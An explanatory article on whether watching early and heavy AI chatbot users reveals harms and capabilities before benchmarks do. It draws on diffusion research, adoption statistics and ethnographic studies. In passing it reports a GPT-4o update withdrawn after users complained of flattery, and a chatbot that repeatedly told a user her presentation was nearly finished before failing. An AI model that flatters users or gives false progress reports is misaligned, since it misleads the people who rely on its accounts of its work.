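# Uneven user adaptation as an early indicator of AI's effects on society

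## The claim and how it can be tested

Uneven user adaptation is the tendency of people to take up artificial intelligence (AI) tools at different speeds and to change their work, study and relationships in different ways once they have them. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) found that 24% of American adults used chatbots daily in February 2026, 25% used them less often and 51% did not use them. Any effects of heavy use should therefore appear in some people well before they change a national average, and a researcher who follows those people might see the effects early.

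Researchers usually find out what an AI model does by running a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule used to compare models. The claim is that watching users gives earlier notice of both risks and new capabilities. Observers would learn of harmful effects, such as dependence on a chatbot or the loss of a skill, before any benchmark detects them. They would also learn that models can do something new before a benchmark shows it. One part of the claim could be true without the other, because benchmarks are much better suited to measuring capabilities than risks.

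### Why users might notice first

A benchmark measures only what its makers thought to ask. Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that a benchmark's two parts, a dataset with the desired answers marked and a metric that turns a model's responses into a score, both reflect its makers' priorities. They cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which leaned towards questions about men and about Western places. Makers are also often vague about what they are trying to measure. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found common weaknesses in construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure.

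*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) contrasts the huge investment in testing AI capabilities with the much smaller effort to document what long personal conversations with chatbots do to users. Most benchmarks also score one reply at a time, so they don't test what happens when someone talks to a chatbot every evening for a month. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) point out that several widely reported harms built up over many exchanges. They also cite an experiment in which 15 leading models did about 39% worse on capability tests when instructions arrived over several turns instead of all at once.

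The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a policy perspective, arguing that tests before release cannot anticipate every way a model will fail, so understanding the risk requires examining real use. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes expert audits of older software that missed serious faults which ordinary users spotted soon after release, sometimes because the fault arose only in a setting the auditors had not foreseen.

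The argument that users can reveal capabilities before benchmarks do rests on the number and variety of things they try. A benchmark tests a model on a chosen set of tasks, prompts and tools. Users bring purposes that nobody planned for, and some find a prompt or a combination of tools that gets more out of the model (researchers call this elicitation). But a developer can run benchmarks before release, so users can find a capability first only if no suitable benchmark existed or the testers failed to elicit it. Users have fewer chances to be first with capabilities than with risks, because somebody must suspect a risk such as emotional dependence before anyone writes a test for it.

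Users also miss things, because they notice only what affects their own lives. They may overlook a wrong answer that sounds right, a harm to someone else, or a harm spread so thinly across a labour market that no single worker can tell it from bad luck. Few people outside a laboratory will discover that a model can help with a dangerous experiment, because few try to use one that way.

### Ways of watching, and what to watch for

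In ethnography, researchers observe and talk with people at length in their ordinary settings. For example, in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) sat with daily chatbot users in their homes and offices for about two hours each. In a diary study, participants record their own behaviour repeatedly and close to the time it happens, so they rely less on memory.

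Usage telemetry, or usage logs, consists of records that a product collects automatically and that companies usually release in aggregate. One sample in *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,764 organisations and more than 17 million ChatGPT messages, which software sorted by task without any researcher reading them individually. Data on this scale gives less detail about each person. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that people asked health questions but could not establish whether the answers were accurate or helped them.

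All of these methods can confuse adoption, which means starting to use a tool, with adaptation, which means a lasting change in how a person or group works, learns or relates to others. In *Adoption Telemetry*, Young (2026) describes one employee who tries an AI assistant twice a week and another whose whole job has changed around it. A usage dashboard counts both as active users. Microsoft's dashboard for its Copilot assistant counts anyone who takes a single intentional action in 28 days. Young also cites data from ActivTrak, a workforce-monitoring company that tracked more than 120,000 workers. Among those who used AI, 82% kept up their use from quarter to quarter, but only about 2% reached the point where AI was consistently part of their workflow. A rise in adoption is therefore weak evidence that anyone's life has changed.

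In *Windows of Opportunity*, Tyre and Orlikowski (1994) studied new process technology in three manufacturing and service organisations. They found that people explored and modified the technology for a brief period after its introduction, before their use of it became routine. The study covers only three organisations and predates chatbots, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. But if the pattern holds for AI tools, a researcher who arrives a year late will find settled habits and have to rely on people's memories of how those habits formed.

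### Dating an effect

To find out who noticed first, an investigator needs three dates for each effect. The first is the earliest recorded observation among users, such as a forum post, an interview or a case report. The second is the earliest formal test that detected the effect. The third is the date of later confirmation, by an experiment, say, or by official statistics. The lead time is the second date minus the first:

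lead time = date of first formal detection − date of first recorded observation

If teachers describe a change in their pupils in March and a benchmark detects the cause in September, the lead time is six months. A negative lead time means that the test came first. The third date isn't used to calculate the lead time, but it determines whether the case counts. A miss is a real effect that observers of users had not recorded by the time a test found it. A false alarm is a reported effect that does not occur or does not last. Reports that nobody has yet confirmed or refuted belong in a separate category, because putting them in another category would assume an answer without evidence.

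Fieldwork and publication need separate dates. Beacock and colleagues did their fieldwork between April and July 2025 and published in July 2026. An observation from that fieldwork could predate a formal test by ten months and still give the public no warning, because it would not be published until after the test.

Another difficulty is that formal tests often appear after a problem is already known. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* announced that emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies would join the company's standard safety tests for future models. A year later, ImpactBench applied 809 measures of helpful and harmful behaviour to ten leading models in six-turn conversations with simulated users. The models avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of evaluations. Because no real people took part, this result shows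 how models behave, and harm to users has to be confirmed by other evidence.

*Everyday algorithm auditing* (Shen et al., 2021) describes two cases that show how the scoring works. Guests on the travel site Booking.com who gave a hotel the lowest mark on every item found that the site still displayed 2.5 out of 10. They tried other combinations, confirmed that 2.5 was the minimum and warned readers in the text of their reviews. The company eventually lowered the minimum to 1. This case counts as a hit, though it attracted little publicity. On the review site Yelp, business owners suspected from about 2011 that the company hid their good reviews when they declined to buy advertising. They compared notes, ran informal tests and filed almost 700 lawsuits, but none succeeded and nobody proved the bias. A strict scorer would call this case unresolved, and a harsher one would call it a false alarm.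 Under either score, the number of people complaining was a poor indicator of whether they were right.

### The problem with hindsight

A list of cases in which users described an effect months before it became widely known is weak evidence for the claim. Millions of people post about AI, so a search of old posts will turn up someone who seemed to foresee almost any outcome. OpenAI's April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, which the company withdrew after users complained of flattery, is the kind of case that ends up on such a list.

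Ecologists have met a version of this problem. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor’s Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated a population that could die out by chance while its living conditions stayed the same. They examined 266 runs that ended in collapse, using two statistics that ecologists treat as warnings of a tipping point: the variance of the population and its autocorrelation, which is how closely each count resembles the one before. Both tended to rise more before these collapses than in a random sample of runs. Anyone who studied only the collapses would have wrongly taken these increases as evidence that conditions were deteriorating.

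The fallacy in the title is to mistake the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis for the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The two can be far apart. Suppose, for illustration, that ten real effects occurred, that users complained early about nine of them, and that another 200 complaints came to nothing. Users then gave warning of 90% of the effects, but only 9 of the 209 complaints, about 4%, were right. A regulator who has just received a complaint needs the second figure, which cannot be calculated from a collection of famous cases. The remedy is to record the signals before the outcomes are known and follow every one of them, including those that seem unimportant.

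### How many people it takes

Whether a small study could have seen an effect at all is a matter of arithmetic. If a share *p* of users shows some behaviour, and a researcher draws *n* users at random, each has a chance of 1 − *p* of not showing it. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of meeting at least one case is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Beacock and colleagues studied 51 people, a large number for an ethnography. The last row of the table uses OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

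| Share of users affected | Chance of at least one case among 51 people | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99% | 29 |
| 1% | 40% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | about 3,000 |
| 0.07% | 3.5% | about 4,300 |

A study of 51 people will almost certainly find a common habit but will probably miss a rare emergency, so finding no cases is weak evidence that none exist. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons a quick rule for the same situation: if a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. For 51 people, that is nearly 6%. Finding one case in 51 is hardly more informative about frequency, since it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 10%. But it does show that the event happens, which may be enough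 for an early warning.

Researchers who want more than one example of a theme need larger samples. Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, calculate that 29 participants give an 80% chance of hearing a theme at least twice if one person in ten holds it. If only one person in a hundred holds it, 51 participants give a chance of about 9%. Braun and Clarke (2016), in *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems*, object that such calculations impose a quantitative logic that does not suit exploratory research. This objection is strong for broad interpretations, such as what a chatbot means to someone, because an analyst develops them from the material and cannot simply count them. It is much weaker for events that either happened or did not, such as a participant stopping a medicine on a chatbot's advice.

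The formula also assumes a random sample, which ethnographers rarely use. Beacock and colleagues deliberately recruited leading-edge users, which can make rare behaviours easier to find. If a behaviour with a share of 0.07% among all users were five times as common among the heaviest users, the chance of finding it in a sample of 51 would rise from 3.5% to about 16% if all 51 were heavy users. But researchers can't then treat the frequency in the sample as the frequency in the population. Interviewers may also fail to recognise a case when they meet one. If they catch only half the cases, the 40% in the table falls to 23%.

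Logs cover enough people to capture rare events, but searching them for those events produces many false positives. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false positives to catch a useful share of such conversations. At a rate of 0.07%, a million weekly users include 700 real cases. A detector that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would find 630 of them, but it would also flag almost 10,000 people who had shown no such signs.

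## What diffusion research says about learning from early users

Heavy and early users can give advance notice only if later users come to resemble them. Since the 1940s, researchers have studied whether this happens as part of their work on diffusion, the spread of a new technology through a population. Most of their evidence comes from farmers, doctors and buyers of household appliances.

### Who adopts first

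The sociologist Everett Rogers drew this work together in *Diffusion of Innovations*, which first appeared in 1962 and reached its fifth edition in 2003. He sorted people by when they adopt a technology:

| Category | Share of adopters |
|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% |
| Early adopters | 13.5% |
| Early majority | 34% |
| Late majority | 34% |
| Laggards | 16% |

The share of adopters in each of Rogers's categories is a convention. Rogers assumed that adoption dates follow a bell curve and divided the curve at standard deviations from the average date, so innovators are those who adopt more than two standard deviations earlier than average. The same shares therefore apply to hybrid maize and to chatbots, and nobody can reliably assign people to categories until the spread is nearly over. Pew estimates that about 49% of American adults now use chatbots. If 95% eventually do, current users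 are about half the final total, and the late majority has only begun to adopt. If use levels off at 60%, current users are already 82% of the final total, and almost all of the late majority has adopted.

Rogers's empirical findings concern what early adopters are like. In a study that helped to found the field, Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross (1943) interviewed 259 Iowa farmers about hybrid seed corn and found that the first to plant it had larger farms, higher incomes and more schooling. Across later studies, Rogers found that earlier adopters also tended to have more education, higher social status, more contacts outside their community and more tolerance of uncertainty, though they were not consistently younger. Neighbours often asked early adopters for advice, but many regarded the innovators, the first 2.5% to adopt, as too unusual to copy. So the first users of a technology may be a worse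 guide to what everyone else will do than the people who adopt it shortly afterwards.

### Why early forecasts are unstable

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, turned the process into an equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969):

f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t)

Here *t* is the time since launch, *F(t)* is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by then, and *f(t)* is the rate at which that share grows. Since 1 − *F(t)* is the share still to adopt, the left side is the adoption rate among those who have not yet adopted. Bass called *p* the coefficient of innovation. It covers adoption that does not depend on earlier users, such as a purchase prompted by advertising. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, measures how much the rate rises as more people adopt.

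Fareena Sultan, John Farley and Donald Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-Analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, averaged 213 applications and arrived at *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38, with time in years. With those values, people adopt at a rate of 3% a year at launch. Once half the eventual adopters have joined, the rest adopt at a rate of 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22% a year. Solving the equation for the moment when most people are joining gives

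t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q) = ln(12.67) / 0.41 ≈ 6.2 years

By then 46% of eventual adopters have joined, and new ones are joining at a rate of 11% of the final total per year. After that the rate falls because fewer people remain to join.

A forecaster has to estimate *p*, *q* and the eventual number of adopters, *m*, all from the same early data. If *N* is the number of adopters so far, the equation becomes

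new adopters per year = pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N²

Early data are enough to estimate the first two terms fairly well, but many combinations of *p*, *q* and *m* produce the same values for them. Only the last term, which slows adoption as the market fills, distinguishes a small market from a large one, and it is tiny at first. In the example above, it lowers the rate of new adoption by about 5% after two years. The table compares that example, which has 100 million eventual adopters, with a market twice the size and slightly lower coefficients.

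| | 100 million eventual adopters (p = 0.03, q = 0.38) | 200 million eventual adopters (p = 0.015, q = 0.345) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters after 1 year | 3.6 million | 3.5 million |
| After 2 years | 8.5 million | 8.4 million |
| After 3 years | 15.1 million | 15.0 million |
| After 4 years | 23.3 million | 23.7 million |
| After 10 years | 81 million | 119 million |
| Peak | 6.2 years | 8.7 years |

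For four years the two markets differ by less than any survey could detect. Vijay Mahajan, Eitan Muller and Bass himself acknowledged in *New Product Diffusion Models in Marketing* (1990) that by the time there are enough data for a reliable estimate, it is too late to use that estimate for forecasting. Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien (1997) showed that estimates from early data also tend to understate the eventual size of the market.

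The equation fits AI tools less well than it fits refrigerators. Its basic form counts each person once, when they adopt, and leaves out anyone who later stops using the product. It also treats the product as fixed, but developers replace AI models every few months. Someone who starts using a chatbot in 2027 will be adopting a different product from the one early users took up in 2023.

### Lead users

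Eric von Hippel, an innovation researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the strongest argument that some early users foreshadow later demand. *Lead Users* (1986) defines lead users as users who already have needs that most of a market will have months or years later, and who stand to gain a great deal from meeting those needs. Because no existing product meets their needs, they often build their own. They differ from Rogers's early adopters, who are quick to take up something that a manufacturer already sells.

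Lead users may work in another field where the same problem is more severe. A team at the manufacturing company 3M wanted better ways to prevent infection in surgery, so it consulted veterinary surgeons, who have to keep wounds clean on patients covered in hair. It also consulted Hollywood make-up artists, who know how to stick things to skin without irritating it.

Gary Lilien, Pamela Morrison and colleagues (2002) tested the method at 3M in *Performance Assessment of the Lead User Idea-Generation Process for New Product Development*. They compared product ideas that the company's divisions funded over the same period. Five came from lead-user projects and 42 from conventional methods, which mostly collected information from typical customers. After a correction for forecasting error, the lead-user ideas had average projected sales of $146 million in their fifth year, against $18 million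 for the others. All five were expected to start a major product line, compared with one of the 42.

The gap is large, but there were only five lead-user ideas, and nobody assigned projects to methods at random, so more enthusiastic or better-supported teams may have chosen the new method. The sales figures were forecasts by 3M's own staff, who knew which method had produced each idea. The study is good evidence that lead users helped 3M find ambitious ideas, but weaker evidence that customers later wanted them.

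Glen Urban and von Hippel (1988) came closer to testing that. They identified lead users of software for designing circuit boards, developed a product concept with some of them, and showed it to a broader sample of users, who strongly preferred it to the alternatives. But all these users did similar work, so the typical user had good reason to want what the lead users wanted. The last step of von Hippel's method is to check whether lead users' needs carry over to the general market. Studies that recruit leading-edge AI users, such as the one by Beacock and colleagues, need the same check.

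Lead-user theory also concerns demand, and its evidence consists of products that people wanted. It gives some support to the claim that unusual users can reveal what AI models will be useful for, but much less to the claim that they reveal harm. People with a pressing need and the skill to meet it are probably among the least likely to accept a wrong answer, so a researcher who selects them may exclude the people a chatbot is most likely to mislead.

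### How early users of AI differ

Early users of AI models have differed from later ones much as Rogers would have expected. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, analysed a million conversations from its consumer website and developer service in February 2026. People who had signed up a year earlier used Claude for personal matters in 38% of their conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users. The tasks that skewed most towards long-standing users included AI research and raising money for a start-up, while newcomers were more likely to ask for haikus, sports scores or party food ideas.

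Some of this difference may arise because people who tried Claude a year earlier and found it useless stopped using it. They do not appear in the data, so the long-standing users are the ones it suited. A researcher who had studied only long-standing users would have learned a lot about programming but little about the ordinary requests that now make up a growing share of use.

The company's survey shows how much an enthusiastic sample can differ from the public. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported on about 9,700 respondents whose answers it could link to their use of Claude, after excluding infrequent users. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics, which account for 4% of American jobs, and only 12% were women. Women delegated whole tasks to Claude less often than men did, even after the researchers adjusted for occupation. Any effect that depends on delegating work would therefore look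 different in a more balanced sample.

Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Anthropic found that people in some poorer countries used Claude for more complex work than people in richer ones. It attributes this to only the earliest, most technical users having adopted Claude in those countries, while casual users have also adopted it elsewhere. If so, the average complexity of use in those poorer countries would fall as more people adopted Claude, even if no individual changed how they used it.

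Rogers warned that his own field suffered from a pro-innovation bias, the assumption that everyone should adopt an innovation quickly. Researchers often worked for organisations that wanted a product to spread, and preferred to study successes because failures leave little evidence. He recommended studying innovations while they are still spreading and asking why people reject or abandon them.

For his doctoral research in 1954, Rogers interviewed an Iowa farmer who refused to use the new agricultural chemicals because he said they were killing songbirds and earthworms. Rogers measured innovativeness by the practices that agricultural experts recommended, so he gave this farmer the lowest score in the sample and labeled him a laggard. Decades later, when organic farming had become respectable, Rogers acknowledged that the man had been ahead of his time. A study of users alone would have missed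 his early warning. Studies of AI users could likewise miss a teacher who stops setting essays or a patient who gives up on a chatbot, either of whom may notice a problem that regular users have learned to live with.

### Measuring the spread across countries

The broadest figures on who has adopted AI come from Microsoft, which publishes estimates for about 150 economies. Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how the company arrives at them. They define a country's AI user share as the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI tools, and estimate it as

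AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

For the first term, Misra and colleagues count visits to sites such as ChatGPT and Gemini from Windows computers whose owners share diagnostic data. They drop anyone with less than 90 minutes of activity in a month, but those 90 minutes cover all tracked activity, so the threshold does not identify regular AI users (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, 2026). Where few people share their data, as in parts of Europe, they mix the local figure with the world average. For a country with half the average sharing rate, the two figures get equal weight.

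The second term corrects for people without a computer. Misra and colleagues divide the number of active Windows devices by Windows's market share and compare the result with the working-age population. They then rescale it so that the least-equipped country scores 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile scores 1.

To estimate AI use on phones, Misra and colleagues assume that people divide their AI use between phone and computer in the same proportion as their other internet traffic. If 10% of a population uses AI on a computer and mobile traffic is one and a half times desktop traffic, they estimate that 15% use it on a phone. To avoid counting people twice, they subtract the product of the two shares, 1.5%, which leaves a total of 23.5%. The subtraction would be correct if using AI on one device didn't make a person more likely to use it on the other. It probably does, so they accept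 that their totals may be slightly too high.

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* gives countries with little data a regional average. Twelve West African countries, from Nigeria to Guinea-Bissau, are all listed at 9.3%, so the dataset can't reveal any differences among them.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the user share at 27.5% in the Global North (the richer industrial countries) and 15.4% in the Global South. The second-quarter figures come from the Thai news agency InfoQuest's (2026) account of Microsoft's September release.

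| Period | Global North | Global South | World | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The divide that Microsoft describes as widening has grown in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. The Bass model predicts that the gap in points will grow at first even when one group is simply following another. If two populations followed the curve two years apart, with *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38, the gap would grow from 11 points in the third year to 22 in the seventh, and then shrink. The figures so far are not enough to tell whether the South is on the same path a few years behind or will level off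 at a lower level.

Access explains much of the difference in AI use between countries. Misra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a country's AI user share and its income per person, although part of this is built in, because their calculation of user share multiplies by the number of computers per person. In Zambia, 12% of the working-age population uses AI, but 34% of those online do. In Pakistan, the figures are 10% and 33%. Across the 15 countries with the lowest internet access in their analysis, the average user share among people online was 23%, slightly above the 20% in the other countries. Calling these populations laggards would wrongly suggest that they are reluctant to use AI, when many people in them lack internet access.

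Microsoft's averages also imply that about two thirds of the world's AI users live in the Global South, because its population is much larger. A researcher who studies daily users in California sees a place with high adoption, but most users live elsewhere.

### Converging states, diverging countries

Anthropic measures something narrower, the use of Claude relative to the working-age population. Within the United States, states that started with lower use have been catching up. The five states with the highest use per person accounted for 30% of the total in August 2025 and 24% in February 2026. If use were equal everywhere, they would account for about 10%.

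Anthropic had earlier estimated that the states would reach roughly equal use in two to five years. With the February data, it revised the estimate to five to nine years. A few months of extra data roughly doubled the forecast, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on the new one either.

Between countries, use of Claude became slightly more concentrated. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of the total, up from 45%. This measure is relative, so unlike Microsoft's gap in percentage points, it would not rise merely because everyone was using more. But it covers only one company's products, and people who can't afford or obtain Claude may use something else. Microsoft estimated that the free Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was two to four times as popular in Africa as in other regions. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's user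 base was becoming more global and more diverse.

### Order of spread and social effects

Diffusion research is most useful for predicting who will adopt next. Early and late adopters among Iowa farmers differed in income, education and connections, and early- and late-adopting countries and occupations differ in similar ways now. The order of adoption can also be stable. The same six countries led Microsoft's ranking in every period from early 2025 to mid-2026, with the United Arab Emirates always first and Singapore second.

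Even so, a change in the product can change the order. South Korea rose from 25th place in the first half of 2025 to 12th a year later. Microsoft attributes the start of this rise to government policy, a craze for AI-generated pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and models that had become much better at Korean. GPT-3.5 scored 16 on the Korean university entrance exam, and GPT-5 scored 100. The explanation is plausible but rests on timing, and because the three causes overlapped, nobody can say how much each contributed.

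Adoption curves do not show what a technology does to people after they adopt it. Rogers complained that researchers in his field rarely studied these consequences. One of his examples came from *Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians* (1952), the anthropologist Lauriston Sharp's study of the Yir Yoront people of northern Australia. Older men had owned the stone axes, and women and younger people had to ask to borrow them. Missionaries then gave steel axes to anyone they thought deserving, including women and young men. The new axes spread easily because they were clearly useful, and older men began borrowing from people who had once depended on them. An adoption curve would have shown only that the steel axes spread successfully. To foresee the damage to the older men's authority, an observer needed to know who had owned the stone axes and what borrowing one had meant.

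An effect that appears among the first users of AI could be stronger or weaker among those who follow. Programmers can often test an answer by running the code, but someone asking about a medicine usually has no such check, so the kind of error that took early users an afternoon to fix could harm later ones. An effect could also weaken, since a habit that depends on using AI all day may never develop in people who only ask it for recipes. An investigator can use diffusion research to identify which group is likely to come next, but then has to check whether the effect appears there too.

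## Ethnography and repeated interviews

Ethnographers, and interviewers who return to the same people, often spend months studying a few dozen participants at most. But unlike people who design benchmarks or questionnaires, they do not have to know in advance what to look for.

### How such studies work

Beacock and colleagues hired market research firms to recruit daily chatbot users through online advertisements. The study included 18 people in New York, 19 in Singapore and 14 in Berlin. Before the home visits, participants recorded three short videos, each about a noteworthy experience with a chatbot. Interviewers followed a standard guide but could pursue whatever came up, and participants often showed them recent chats on their own devices. In each city, four participants also brought a friend or relative to a further interview, so the researchers could compare what people said about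 themselves with what someone close to them had noticed. Twelve people later gave a follow-up interview and responded to the researchers' first interpretations.

Researchers turn this material into findings by coding it, or attaching a short label to each passage that bears on their question. They group the labels into broader themes, return to the transcripts to look for passages that don't fit, and revise. Beacock and colleagues finished with 315 coded observations. Two people can code the same transcripts separately to check that the labels do not depend on one person's judgement. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of Chinese painters, used this check and reports agreement above 80%. High agreement means that the two people applied the labels consistently, though the labels may still miss what is important in the transcripts.

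The last step is to compare different people's accounts, or one person's accounts at different times. Some teams also vary what participants experience. Johnson, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Innovation*, gave nine American families a "family wellness assistant" for four weeks and varied the order in which each family received different kinds of human support. The assistant did not exist yet, so researchers wrote its replies behind the scenes. Parents typed over each other and constantly switched subjects, with one couple going from house-hunting to holiday plans to potty training in 20 minutes.

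A test with one user at a time would not have revealed this problem, and the team saw it before there was a product to test. But Johnson and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models struggle with group conversations, so formal testing had already found the problem. The families also all had incomes above $125,000, and a busy household with less money might use such an assistant quite differently.

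### What a fixed questionnaire leaves out

*Factors Impacting Developer Efficiency* (Ribeiro, Alves et al., 2026) followed 27 software developers on a Brazilian training programme from February to June 2026. In each of twelve rounds, the developers answered yes-or-no questions about what had slowed their work. None of the 49 questions in the first questionnaire concerned generative AI.

The subject came up in eight interviews held between the second and fifth rounds. Developers described AI answers that were incomplete or took several attempts to correct. The researchers explored this in ten more interviews and added three questions about AI in the tenth round. In each of the last three rounds, six of the 27 developers reported not using AI on a task where it could have helped, and three to five reported spending significant time checking or adjusting AI-written code.

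The interviews therefore revealed the problem roughly two months before the questionnaire did. The gap can't be dated more precisely because the paper's abstract places the discovery nine rounds into the study, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot match interviews to exact weeks. Every questionnaire also had two open text boxes, one of which invited developers to add anything the other questions had missed, but nobody mentioned AI there in the early rounds. The problem came out first in conversation, where an interviewer could ask about tools and follow up on the answer.

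This is good evidence that interviews can help fix a questionnaire, but weak evidence that they reveal something previously unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a 2024 pilot study that had already described unreliable AI answers and the effort of checking them, so with better preparation they could have asked about AI from the start. AI was the most common interview theme, with 31 coded excerpts, but unclear requirements had 29. The second set of interviews deliberately asked about AI, which partly explains why it ranked first.

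In the second round of the survey, 16 developers said they lacked technical knowledge they needed. Only three said so in the ninth round, but eight did in the tenth, so a single survey in the ninth would have wrongly suggested that the problem was almost solved. Part of the fall was due to missing answers, because only 13 people responded in the ninth round. The three developers were 23% of those who responded, about twice the 11% that the researchers reported for the whole group.

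### Feeling more capable despite errors

Beacock and colleagues' main finding is that participants commonly felt months of chatbot use had increased their agency, which the researchers define as people's ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them. Participants described getting tasks done, thinking more clearly, managing their emotions and handling relationships better. Fewer felt better able to deal with institutions, though one father in Singapore said a chatbot had taught him enough about autism to judge the clinicians treating his son.

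These gains often mattered more to them than accuracy. Rhonda (all names are pseudonyms), an American business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, partly because she felt it had earlier helped her leave a religious cult. A medical student who received a wrong figure in investment advice was not bothered by the error either, saying, "It isn't supposed to be reliable."

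Older theories of how people trust machines hold that reliable performance builds trust and errors destroy it. If many people instead keep using a chatbot because of how it makes them feel about themselves, its score on an accuracy benchmark will be a poor predictor of how much they rely on it. That would be a risk that is hard to see without talking to users.

However, the researchers recruited only people who used a chatbot every day, so anyone who had given up after a ruined presentation would not have qualified. The study shows that some people carry on after serious errors, but not how often errors drive people away. Beacock and colleagues also do not report how many of the 51 participants weighed errors in this way. Google, which makes the Gemini chatbot, funded the research and employed four of the nine authors.

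Participants' feelings also cannot establish whether they had become more capable, and several had doubts themselves. Travis, who used AI for data analysis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". The feeling of greater agency is well documented and the fear of losing skills is plausible, but finding out whether people became more or less capable would require testing their skills before and after a long period of use.

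The study is most useful for suggesting what to investigate next. People with unpredictable lives and little support reported the largest gains and used chatbots for the most sensitive matters. Angela, who worked several jobs and had recently lost a parent, called hers a "big sister" and credited it with reversing her prediabetes. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with a close circle of friends, used his for paperwork and lesson planning. Participants who lacked confidence were more likely to defer to the chatbot, and one of them repeatedly got stuck rewriting the same work email.

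The researchers arrived at these explanations after hearing the interviews, and they could probably have explained the opposite pattern too. If people with unstable lives had reported smaller gains, the researchers could easily have said that these people had no time to learn to use the tool well. To test the explanation properly, somebody would have to define an unstable life in advance and check the prediction on new people.

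The study's public warning came after a related benchmark, HumanAgencyBench, which Beacock and colleagues cite. The benchmark appeared in 2025 and measures how well AI assistants support human agency, but not how capable their users feel.

### Five years with the same painters

In 2021, Meng and colleagues recruited 17 Chinese digital painters (11 professionals and 6 hobbyists) through social media, before most of them had used generative AI. Every year until 2025, the painters rated twelve statements from 0 to 10 and then gave an interview of about an hour. According to the paper's text, 13 of them completed the last two rounds, but its table of participants lists 14.

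| Average rating | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive about using AI in creative work | 2.2 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Copyright and authorship of AI works need clarifying | 7.8 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

In 2021 most of the painters treated image generators as toys. A year later AI pictures were common on their forums, and the painters were angry. Words such as "ugly" and "trash" appeared 155 times in the 2022 interviews, 34 times in 2023 and hardly at all in 2024. Better models partly explain this change, but for the professionals a bigger reason was pressure from colleagues who were using AI and clients who had begun to expect it. One painter said in 2024 that he still thought his own work looked better, but that this no longer mattered.

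Their agreement that AI might reduce demand for art or damage artists' careers fell sharply after 2022, to about 2.5 out of 10 among a group of professionals and nearly 4 among hobbyists by 2025. Yet in that year's interviews, five painters reported lower pay, fewer jobs or unemployment. One used to make one concept drawing a week and now made three a day with AI, for almost the same salary.

The wording of the question may account for some of the mismatch. A painter can be in as much demand as ever while earning far less for each picture, and no statement asked about pay. The way the researchers chose the group matters too. For the comparison with hobbyists, Meng and colleagues used only five professionals, all of whom had kept that status throughout. Their table of participants lists three other painters who worked professionally in 2022 and did not in 2023, one of whom had returned by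 2024. The paper does not explain why they stopped. But the people with the best reason to worry may have been missing from the reassuring figure. (This cannot be the whole explanation, since the average for all participants fell as well.)

The painters remained concerned about authorship. In 2022 they feared that companies would train models on their work without permission. By 2025 they were also deciding which parts of a picture had to remain their own. One sketched by hand, let AI add the colour and then corrected the result. Another always drew the character's face without AI.

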